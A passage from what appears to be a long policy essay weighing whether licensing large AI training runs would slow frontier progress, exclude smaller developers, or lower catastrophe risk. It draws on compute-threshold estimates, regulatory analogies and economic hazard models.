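His guess for GPT-6 looks too high for a single run, since it is about as much as OpenAI's whole computing budget for 2026. On a $1 billion run, $25 million is 2.5 percent and $250 million is 25 percent. The estimate holds up better against a company's yearly spending, which is the fairer comparison because the testing budget is also yearly. $250 million is 0.5 percent of OpenAI's computing budget and about 2 percent of Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use. With budgets growing fivefold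 a year, an added cost of 1 to 2 percent equals two to five days of budget growth.

The writer Rohit Krishnan replied in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that compliance slows an organization by much more than it costs. For example, he put Facebook's legal department at about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, but thought the strain on the business was far greater. He gave no measurement of the strain, and he accepted that the lawyers might prevent enough harm to justify it. Alexander's tenfold adjustment was also meant to cover this sort of friction, so Krishnan's objection partly double-counts it.

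Still, multiplying a cost is a poor way to estimate lost time. If a team runs seven-day experiments and has to wait a day for a lawyer to approve each one, it completes an eighth fewer experiments, even if the lawyer's salary is a tiny part of the budget.

Alexander is probably right about the bills he was discussing, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. None of them would have made a developer wait for permission to train, so his figure doesn't apply to a training license, which could cut the rate of new models by a quarter while adding little to a company's expenses. Alexander allows that safety rules may one day be strong enough to slow American AI substantially.

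### Ways to make progress without a license

A developer can get some of the benefit of a large run without doing one by training a smaller model on a larger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training computation. One licensed run could therefore lead to several strong models that needed no license, unless the rules also counted the computation behind their training data.

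A developer could also do more training after the main run. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) cites estimates that this can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the usual American threshold, might then perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10^26 or more.

Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computation when it responds to a question. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem before it replies and generally does better with more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and math, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. A training license would not cover this additional computation because it happens after training.

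*Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* predicted that companies would relabel new models as updates. This works only if the regulator ignores later training. If the regulator counts it, a generous allowance for updates would still let years of progress happen under one license, while a strict allowance could leave a company that updates its models every month waiting for much of the year.

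These substitutes reduce the delay only if the developer wouldn't have used them anyway. Most developers already train their models further after the main run and let them reason for longer, and they would do the same with a larger model. If the license confines them to a smaller one, they lose the capability that the larger run would have added. Some substitutes also need a lot of computation. In early 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic said they could keep expanding reinforcement learning at their current pace for only a year or two before reaching the limits of their data centers, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

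A license might also lead more researchers to look for efficient methods. Alexander doubts that American restrictions on chip exports to China, a similar case, have this effect, because he thinks researchers in both countries are already working as hard as they can on efficiency. If he is right, a license would make efficient methods more valuable without producing many more of them.

### How quickly a fixed threshold loses its grip

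If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP now and algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, it will take 10^25 FLOP after ln 10 / ln g years. That time depends heavily on g, and researchers disagree widely about g.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the yearly efficiency gain at 2- to 6-fold, based on a 2024 study. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given level of performance was falling 5- to 10-fold a year. They then looked only at open models, to remove the effect of competition on prices, and divided out the falling cost of hardware. This left an efficiency gain of about 3-fold a year, although prices reflect the cost of running models more directly than that of training them. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a gain of only 1.6-fold a year with the amount of data and model size held fixed.

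The highest estimate here comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier development. For each level of capability, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) identifies the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training computation than any earlier model. The slope of a line through those models shows how quickly the computation required fell. The median slope gave a 16-fold reduction a year, and a subjective weighting of the slopes gave 60-fold.

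| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 4.9 | Gundlach, with data and model size fixed |
| 3 times | 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues |
| 6 times | 1.3 | Top of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| 10 times | 1.0 | Ho's best guess for Epoch AI |
| 60 times | 0.6 | Highest estimate from MIRI |

MIRI's question, how little compute developers need to match a capability that somebody has already reached, is closest to the one that matters for a threshold. But each line rests on only a few models, and Ho warns that this method has occasionally produced absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar method, found anything from 2-fold to 400-fold with a median of about 10, and called the approach quite unreliable. MIRI forecast 20-fold for the following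 year, with an 80 percent chance that the figure would be between 2 and 200. The threshold would erode tenfold in more than three years at the low end of that range and in about five months at the high end.

The license itself could slow the erosion, because holding back the largest runs might also hold back measured gains in efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer methods at a very small scale, around 10^15 FLOP, and found that all the improvements tested gave a combined efficiency gain of only about eightfold. An earlier estimate for the whole field was 22,000-fold over a decade. The paper attributes most of the difference to two changes that help more as runs get larger: the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent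 Algorithms* infers that the gains would have looked much smaller if computation hadn't grown.

The evidence for this is thin. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger. Ho also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training computation, and he thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

These rates also suggest the most a license could slow the frontier. Suppose the regulator refused every run above 10^26 FLOP, every developer complied and none moved abroad. Researchers call the product of computation and efficiency effective compute. If computation had been growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute would have been growing fifteenfold a year. Under the refusals it would grow only threefold a year. Capability tends to rise with the logarithm of effective compute, so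 progress would continue at ln 3 / ln 15, or about 40 percent of its former pace. If efficiency grew sixfold a year instead, progress would continue at a little over half its former pace. The slowdown would be greater if efficiency gains depend on larger runs.

### Do larger initial runs still drive progress?

This assumes that large runs matter as much as they did when governments chose their thresholds. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that they might not. Reports at the time suggested that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs, in which a model first learns from a huge body of text. Text was also limited. The world had an estimated 300 trillion tokens, and a leading model already used about 15 trillion. Meanwhile, new models that reasoned before answering were improving quickly. If progress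 no longer came mainly from larger pretraining runs, a rule aimed at those runs would lose much of its effect.

The evidence since then partly supports him. Ho observed that models improved without much growth in training computation, which fits the argument well. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP and describes computation at the time of use as an additional source of progress. Developers also still need chips. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing for training, research and internal use rose from at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 to at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. More of the important computation may now happen outside the initial run, in experiments, reinforcement learning and the production of training data.

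This affects which computation a license should count. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the initial run, partly because later training usually took about 1 percent as much computation. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported that industry observers put later training at 10 to 20 percent of the total and expected it to grow. A license that covers only the initial run would now miss a substantial part of the computation and give developers a reason to shift more of it to later training.

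### Updating the threshold or regulating the developer

One remedy is to change the threshold regularly. Heim and Koessler cite better methods as a reason to lower it. Their reasons to raise it are evidence that models of a given size are harmless and cheaper computing that brings smaller developers under the rule. A threshold that followed a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would fall from 10^26 to 10^25 in about two years. Many more developers might then need a license, which would lengthen the regulator's queue. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, officials could not lower the threshold.

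Heim and Koessler would use computation only as a first filter, then test what a model can do to decide what precautions it needs. This is hard to do for a training license, because the regulator has to decide before the model exists. The regulator could test the developer's previous model, or approve the run in stages and test the new model along the way. Caputo suggests that regulators also monitor data, the computation used to run models, and new methods, which would require a larger and more expert staff.

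Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the training run. Their sample rules cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure alone in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). It would remain covered however it divided its work between large runs, small ones and later training.

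Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the rules should be. If the whole company were licensed, as a bank is, the developer could start training runs without asking permission for each one. It would then gain much less from substitution, but it would also avoid the wait before every run, which is the part of a training license most likely to slow the frontier. To slow such a company, a regulator would have to act deliberately, for instance by capping its yearly computation.

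A spending threshold also becomes less effective over time. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that costs $1 billion in computing today will cost about $100 million in a little over two years, even if chips get no cheaper. A new company could then reach it while spending far less than the threshold.

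## Would smaller developers be kept from the frontier?

A license with a fixed cost takes a bigger share of a small budget than of a large one. The $10 million fixed cost in the earlier example adds 1 percent to the cost of a $1 billion run and 20 percent to the cost of a $50 million run. A large developer can pay it out of revenue, while a start-up usually has to raise the money before it has sold anything.

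A high compute threshold protects small developers by exempting their runs. In mid-2024, when a run of 10^26 FLOP cost an estimated $70 million, few start-ups could have afforded one anyway. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and *Certified Safe* estimates that the amount a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. At that rate, the same run would cost about $29 million at the end of 2026 and $10 million at the start of 2030, when a $10 million license would double the cost. Prices may have fallen more slowly than that, since chips are scarce and most start-ups rent them at the market rate. Still, a fixed threshold will apply to smaller and smaller companies as computation gets cheaper.

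### Who can afford the chips

For now, the price of chips excludes far more companies than a license would. A training run of 10^26 operations takes 20,000 chips nearly five months at the speed assumed earlier. *Certified Safe* gives a price of $30,000 for Nvidia's H100, so those chips would cost $600 million, or 60 times the fixed cost of the license.

A developer can rent chips instead, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for nearly all their computing, but it then competes with them for capacity. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million and Meta's frontier lab about 1 million. Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, was using 615,000, which would still be enough for 30 such runs at once if it used them for nothing else.

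The number of developers that would need a license depends heavily on the training-compute threshold. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. They came from 12 developers, including the start-ups Mistral and Inflection and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Only xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26 FLOP.

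| Threshold | Models above it in mid-2025 | Developers | Projected number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 33 | 12 | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2, one of them speculative | 2 | About 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030 |

The projection for the lower threshold comes from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a 2025 forecast, and the one for the higher threshold comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI's range for the start of 2027 is wide, from about 10 models to about 80. Both projections count models, not companies, and the developers on the mid-2025 list had about three models each, so 30 models might come from ten companies.

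The counts are rough because companies seldom publish how much computation they used. When Epoch AI infers the figure from a model's test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It had no figure for several models from OpenAI and Google. It later made a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025. If that is right, GPT-5 would not have needed a license at the American threshold.

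### Which developers a license would turn away

xAI reached the frontier as a newcomer with large financial backing. Musk founded the company in 2023, and by May 2024 investors valued it at $24 billion, according to *Certified Safe*. In February 2025 it released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A $10 million fee would not have kept out a company with that much backing.

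A licensing requirement is more likely to stop a newcomer that has raised hundreds of millions of dollars, plans a run just above the threshold and has nothing else to sell. If it had $500 million and spent $25 million a month on staff and rented chips, it would spend a tenth of its money during a two-month review and 30% during a six-month one. An established developer could keep selling its previous model while it waited.

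Newcomers may also face longer reviews. *Certified Safe* cites research on product approval that found firms with many products tend to get faster decisions and need to prove less. A company that applies every year learns what the regulator wants, and the regulator learns how far to trust its test results. A first-time applicant has neither advantage, even if the written rules are the same for everyone.

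Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, find it harder to earn back the cost of a license, because other companies can offer the same model to customers without having paid to train it. And if a license requires the developer to guard the parameters against theft and monitor the model in use, as Smith suggests, a developer that intends to publish the parameters can't qualify for one, however much money it has.

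Most of the leading open-weight models wouldn't have needed a license, though. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, all from Chinese developers, took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the European threshold and about a twentieth of the American one. If their developers increased training computation fivefold a year, as the developers of the largest models have done, their models would reach the American threshold of 10^26 in late 2027 or early 2028. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, at 3.8 × 10^25, was already well above the European threshold in 2024.

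No university is on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, and a license requirement at 10^26 FLOP would hardly affect what universities can train. Falcon, one of the most capable open models of 2023, had 40 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule, its training took 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about 400 times less than the American threshold. Universities would lose more if licensing discouraged companies from publishing large models, because many academics study models they could never afford to train.

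### Following closely without a license

A developer that can't train at the frontier can still get close to it. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. On its index, which combines the results of many tests, the gap is about 8 points, roughly the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI earlier measured the gap at three months and 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says it has widened slightly since October 2025.

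The index also shows how little computation a follower may need. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148.2, and xAI's Grok 4, released six months earlier, scored 147.4. The difference is within the scores' uncertainty, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 86 times as much computation to train. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and the comparison is extreme, since Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that Grok 4 was inefficient for its size.

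Other evidence gives a wider range. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, estimates that the gap has been three to seven months since the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It calls the available comparisons incomplete because they test coding with a simple standard setup instead of the tools developers train their models to use. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture. Developers can also tune a model to score highly on well-known tests, so the gap in ordinary use may be larger. Still, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and other tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth.

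Followers stay close to the frontier partly by copying. Once one company has shown that something works, others know where to put their effort, and they learn the details from publications and from researchers who change jobs. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. One of these, DeepSeek's R1, took an estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for o1.

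A follower can also use distillation, which doesn't take much data. Researchers have distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, a Chinese developer, of distilling its Claude models, and Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from them.

Distillation transfers narrow skills better than broad knowledge. R1 scored 97.3 percent on a mathematics test, and a model distilled from it with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9 percent. On graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent and the small model scored 33.8 percent. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent on the same science questions.

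Epoch AI guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation lets a developer come very close to the frontier with several times less computation, but probably not ten times less. If the saving is fivefold, a follower could approach a model trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP by using 8 × 10^25, and it wouldn't need a license at the American threshold. A year later, with leading runs five times as large, it would need 4 × 10^26 FLOP and would therefore need a license, unless better methods had reduced the computation required to below the threshold.

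Distillation also depends on access to the leading models, so followers have less to learn from if the leading companies offer their best models only to selected customers. Neither copying nor distillation is likely to put a follower ahead. A license with a high threshold would therefore do more to keep small developers from leading than from following a few months behind.

### What earlier rules did to small firms

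The best evidence on regulation and small technology firms comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares venture funding in the European Union and the United States before and after that date. Relative to the American figures, the number of European deals fell by 17.6 percent and the average deal shrank by 39.6 percent. These estimates are reliable only if funding in the two places would otherwise have followed the same path.

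In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and that half as many new ones arrived. They also estimated that, in the long run, users would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps, so at least some of the missing apps were useful.

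A third study, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023), tracked which suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the law took effect, the websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, which raised concentration among suppliers by 17 percent, with Google and Facebook gaining share. The overall change had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, where regulators were paying most attention.

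These percentages don't carry over to a training license, because the GDPR applied to almost anyone who handled Europeans' personal data, including people who had written a single app, whereas a license at 10^26 FLOP would apply to perhaps a dozen companies. The reactions of investors and business customers are more relevant. When investors couldn't tell what the rules would cost, they put less money into young companies, and they might react the same way to an unpredictable license. The websites cut small suppliers to protect themselves. A cloud company liable for unlicensed training on its chips might likewise prefer to rent to developers that already had a license.

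Medical devices are a closer comparison because a manufacturer needs approval before it can sell a new high-risk device. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to seek US approval for a new type of device waited 7.2 months (34 percent) longer than those that followed it. Small firms were less likely to be first, which fits the idea that waiting strains their finances most. The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay. Approval became much faster once the regulator had published objective guidelines for that type of device.

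Large AI developers would usually be the first to apply for a run of a new size, and they would have to wait while an inexperienced regulator worked out what to ask. A smaller developer that applied a year later could benefit from the answers, which would partly offset its lack of a track record. But this helps small companies only when they follow others. A start-up that wanted to attempt something new would face the longer wait and would also lack a track record.

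### Do incumbents want a barrier?

Opponents of licensing have said since 2023 that established companies support it to keep rivals out. Americans for Prosperity's *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* appeared the week Altman asked the Senate to create a licensing agency. The group, which campaigns for free markets, argued that Altman could easily support a license because OpenAI already had billions of dollars behind it. It said a promising start-up would have no reason to grow past the size at which compliance costs began.

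Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) draws on more direct experience. Its author, Tom Wheeler, chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. He writes that broadcast licenses were originally meant to promote competition and a diversity of voices as well as to prevent interference, but the industry gradually got those duties weakened or removed. In his account, license holders became near-monopolists and then used their economic power to gain political power.

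An FCC license has to exclude somebody, because two stations can't broadcast on the same frequency in the same place, while a government could give a training license to every AI developer that met the conditions. Wheeler himself says AI models aren't scarce in the way the airwaves are. But an understaffed licensing office could make the licenses scarce. It would then have to choose among applicants, and large companies with experienced lawyers would probably do well.

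Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for doubting predictions of AI catastrophe, argue in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. They add that these companies would gain influence over policy, because they could dismiss critics as outsiders who lack expertise. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues are more cautious in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, saying that some proposals could favor powerful incumbents even if they also served a legitimate public purpose.

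Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that licensing won't work, because training costs fall so fast that too many people will soon be able to build any given model. Licensing could fail in this way and still concentrate the industry, as they warn, if law-abiding start-ups gave up while reckless developers trained without permission. But if everyone evaded the rule, it would not protect incumbents. Wheeler's argument has a similar tension, because he thinks free open models offer a way around a license. That would limit the incumbents' advantage to the most capable models.

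Altman may have wanted an advantage over rivals and also believed that the danger was real, but his motives wouldn't change how the license affected other companies. The license's design matters more, and supporters have proposed several ways to protect small firms.

One option is to exempt small companies by revenue or spending, as the FRONTIER Act does for its audits. This would spare most start-ups. But a revenue test could also exempt a newcomer with billions from investors and no sales, even if it was training the world's largest model.

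Another is to charge large applicants more. *Certified Safe* suggests using their fees to subsidize small and new firms, and says this would solve the problem fairly easily. But lower fees would reduce only part of the cost. Suppose half of the $10 million in the example is a fee to the regulator, and the regulator instead charges 0.5 percent of the cost of the run. The developer with a $50 million run would pay a fee of $250,000, and its licensing costs would fall from 20 percent of the cost of the run to 10.5 percent. It would still have to pay for the tests and documents, and it would wait just as long. *Certified Safe* also recommends that the regulator give new applicants more help, which could shorten the wait. A regulator that depends on fees from a few large companies might become reluctant to offend them, so the fee system would need safeguards against regulatory capture.

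A threshold that rises with the frontier would exempt more developers behind the frontier than any other remedy. If only runs using more than a tenth of the largest run's computation needed a license, Epoch AI's middle projection implies that about 11 notable models would need one in 2030, with 3 in its low case and 56 in its high case. A fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover a total of more than 200. Under the rising threshold, a start-up could grow for years without applying for a license, which answers much of the complaint from Americans for Prosperity. But the regulator would stop reviewing models of a size it had once considered dangerous.

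These protections weaken the LessWrong commenter's argument, which relies partly on a license keeping smaller companies from the frontier. With generous exemptions and a rising threshold, a license would turn away very few developers that could afford the chips. It would exclude many more only if the government kept the threshold fixed as computing became cheaper, or reviewed applications so slowly that newcomers ran out of money.

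## Does slower development lower the chance of catastrophe?

If a two-month review delayed each of three successive model releases, 18 months of development would take 24. Whether the extra six months make a catastrophe more or less likely depends on where the danger comes from.

Suppose all the risk is state hazard, which accrues with time, and that it runs at 1 percent a month. The cumulative hazard is then 0.18 over 18 months and 0.24 over 24. A cumulative hazard of H means a probability of 1 − e^(−H) that the catastrophe happens during the period, so a delay from 18 to 24 months raises the risk from 16.5 percent to 21.3 percent. The risk rises because people live with dangerous models for six more months.

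Now suppose all the hazard is step hazard, which comes with each gain in capability. If each of the three new models adds 0.06, the total is 0.18 and the risk is 16.5 percent at either pace.

Delay lowers the risk only if something else changes too. Hurrying might be dangerous in itself. If monthly step hazard rises with the square of the speed, developers working at three quarters of their old pace face 56 percent of the old monthly hazard, for 24 months instead of 18. The total hazard falls to 0.135 and the risk to 12.6 percent. Most supporters of delay rely instead on people learning how to make AI safer in the meantime.

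### Adding safety research

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a model that combines both kinds of hazard with growing safety knowledge. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, follows development from the point where AI fully automates the engineering work behind new models to the point where it surpasses human experts in every scientific field. At full speed this takes 18 months. Companies spend half of their computing on capability research, 5 percent on safety research and the rest on customers. The catastrophe is a loss of human control, so the model leaves out misuse. At any moment,

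hazard per month = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is capability, which rises from 0 to 1 over the period. The state hazard, h(F), is the hazard of having a model that capable in use. The step hazard, k(F), is the hazard per unit of capability gained, and multiplying it by the speed of progress gives a monthly figure. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves both hazards for the current model and every later one.

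In Gan's main scenario, a month of safety research at the usual level adds 0.086 to S and cuts all later hazard by 8.3 percent. A year adds 1.03 and cuts later hazard by 64 percent.

At full speed the cumulative hazard is 1.39, which means a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Suppose instead that companies stop capability research for 12 months at the start and carry on with their usual safety research. The pause adds only about 0.02 to the hazard, because the first model isn't very dangerous. The hazard over the remaining 18 months falls from 1.39 to 0.49. The total is about 0.51, which means a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

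The 75 and 40 percent are judgments that Gan borrowed from *How to pace the US frontier*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in August 2026. The group gave the numbers as an example of what risk assessors might conclude, and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of development and the difficulty of making AI safe. Its 40 percent was for a system in which outside assessors limit the risk each company may take while the United States stays ahead of China, not for a pause. Because Gan chose the 8.3 percent a month so that a 12-month pause would produce the same 40 percent, the calculation can't confirm that a year's pause nearly halves the risk. It only gives the rate at which safety research would have to work for that to be true.

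Many people would start from a lower figure than 75 percent. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. When he repeats the calculation with a 25 percent risk at full speed, the pause lowers the risk to 10 percent. The calculation is built so that the pause cuts cumulative hazard by the same proportion in both cases.

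Greenblatt (2025) gives a wider range of estimates, from a 75 percent risk of AI takeover if almost nobody works on safety to 7 percent under strong international cooperation with ten years for safety work. His intermediate plans give developers one to three years, or a lead of two to nine months. Plans with more time also involve more effort, so the estimates don't separate the effect of delay from the effect of trying harder.

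### What companies do with the time

Gan's formula can separate the two. The table shows the chance of catastrophe after a pause at the start of the period, with computing power held constant while companies wait. The 40, 15 and 10 percent figures are Gan's results, and the others follow from his formula.

| What companies do during the pause | 12 months, starting from 75 percent | 12 months, starting from 25 percent | 2 months, starting from 75 percent |
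|---|---|---|---|
| Learn nothing about safety | 76 | Just over 25 | 75 |
| Put all computing into serving customers | 57 | 16 | 72 |
| Continue their usual safety research | 40 | 10 | 69 |
| Move capability computing into safety research | 15 | 3 | 62 |

Companies that only serve customers still learn about safety, because Gan assumes that half of normal safety progress needs no computing of its own. For example, they can study models already in use. Companies that move their capability computing into safety research learn 2.16 times as fast as usual, a figure that reflects his assumption of diminishing returns to extra computing.

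Whether companies spend a pause on safety work or on serving customers matters more than how long the pause lasts. Two months of intensive safety work lowers the risk to 62 percent, close to the 57 percent reached after a full year of serving customers. A license that makes every company wait does not determine how they use the time. If a company cuts its safety staff to pay for the license, it could even end the delay with less safety knowledge than it had before.

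A two-month license review would also do less than the two-month column suggests. The pause in Gan's model stops all progress in capability, whereas a developer waiting for a training license could keep experimenting below the threshold. The modeled pause is also well timed, because it comes just as AI starts to automate its own development, while a licensing requirement adopted in 2027 might come years too early.

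However, a pause at that moment needs only weak assumptions to be worthwhile. Waiting adds 0.00235 to the cumulative hazard in the first month, and 1.39 is still to come. Safety research therefore has to remove only about 0.17 percent of later hazard each month to make up for the wait, a fiftieth of the rate that Gan assumes. Starting from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 doesn't change this, because the present and future danger shrink together. A pause at that point would raise the risk only if safety research were nearly useless or if the models already in use were far more dangerous, compared with later ones, than Gan supposes.

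### Slowing down all the way through

A license might slow every stage of development instead of stopping it once. The closest case in Gan's work is a rule that caps the share of computing every company may spend on capability research. If the rule may delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the best version cuts that share from 50 percent to 7.7 percent. Development then takes 30 months and the risk is 47 percent. If the risk started at 25 percent, the same proportional cut in hazard would lower it to about 12 percent.

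If the full-speed period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the risk under the rule is 43 percent. With no limit on delay, the best rule in the main scenario would extend the 18-month period to 69 months and lower the risk to 6 percent. That would require that no one else catch up for nearly six years.

No estimate of a license's cost is nearly high enough to cut research by that much. Only long waits for licenses or many refusals would have a comparable effect.

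The result also depends on safety research continuing. Without it, a slower pace raises the risk at every level of capability spending in Gan's scenario. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper that uses the same model, finds that cutting capability research to 7.7 percent without safety research would add 5.4 percentage points to the risk. Companies would spend longer at each level of capability and take just as many dangerous steps.

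An early pause is an exception even then. In the same paper, a 12-month pause in which nobody learns anything lowers the risk by 4.7 points if computing power keeps growing, because companies resume with more chips and pass through the later, more dangerous levels faster. This result assumes that moving fast adds no danger of its own, but people who worry about an overhang think it does.

Gan used Anthropic's Claude to help derive the algebra and write the simulation code, and he says he checked all of its output. Readers can check the pause calculations by hand. The larger doubts are about his assumptions that computing power grows at the same rate whatever the rule, that the danger ends when AI surpasses human experts, and that the hazard from each step is proportional to speed.

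The formula also leaves out misuse, which could change the balance. A pause on training would give a criminal who already has a capable open-weight model more time to use it, but it would also give everyone else more time to fix software and prepare for biological attacks before a stronger model arrives. To account for misuse, the formula would have to count these defenses as safety knowledge, and they might improve at a very different rate from research on controlling AI.

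### Economists who favor faster growth

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue nearly the opposite about technology in general: speeding it all up tends to lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. One reason is that society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. The other is that society gets rich sooner, and richer people are willing to give up more for safety. Risk may therefore rise at first and fall later, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve, and faster growth brings the safer period sooner.

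This depends on some dangerous technology already existing. If the world faced no risk while development was stopped, stopping would always be the safest choice. But with any state hazard, stopping forever makes a catastrophe almost certain. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

If the same experiments happen earlier, the total hazard from them stays the same. But if the hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experiments, faster growth adds risk, according to a passage of the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). In that case, the safest speed is somewhere between stopping and going as fast as possible. Nobody knows whether today's AI companies are above or below it.

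The case for speed is weaker against a training license because a license would slow only the largest AI runs and leave vaccine research, computer security and most AI safety work alone. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as a single thing that moves faster or slower. A rule that slows dangerous work while protective work continues could lower risk even if slowing both would raise it. The case for speed would be stronger if AI turned out to be the main source of protective technology, because a license would then delay that protection too.

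In 2016, before large language models existed, Charles Jones modeled the choice between growth and safety. In his model, inventors can work on ordinary products or on technology that saves lives. As people get richer, another purchase adds less to their lives while another year of life stays valuable, so society moves its inventors toward safety. This shift depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out that growth in this model only competes with safety for inventors and isn't itself harmful.

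Jones applied similar reasoning to AI in 2024. He imagined a government that can run an AI which speeds up growth but carries a constant chance of extinction each year, and asked how long it should keep the AI running. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) says the answer depends heavily on the same assumption about consumption. If the AI also cures diseases, the government should accept a much larger total risk, because it is risking lives to save lives rather than to gain goods.

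Jones (2024) asks how much danger to accept in return for AI's benefits. A reader could agree with him that a rich society should run the AI for only a short time, or that one with a lot of illness should run it for longer, without taking a view on whether a licensing delay makes AI safer.

Economists also disagree about how society learns that a new technology is dangerous. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's 2024 model supports gradual adoption when people find out about the risks over time. Joshua Gans's 2025 model, in which people learn by using the technology, generally favors faster adoption. Both could be right about AI, because some faults show up in lengthy laboratory work and others only when millions of people use a model. A training license would still let people learn from finished models, but it would delay what they could learn from the next one.

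### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

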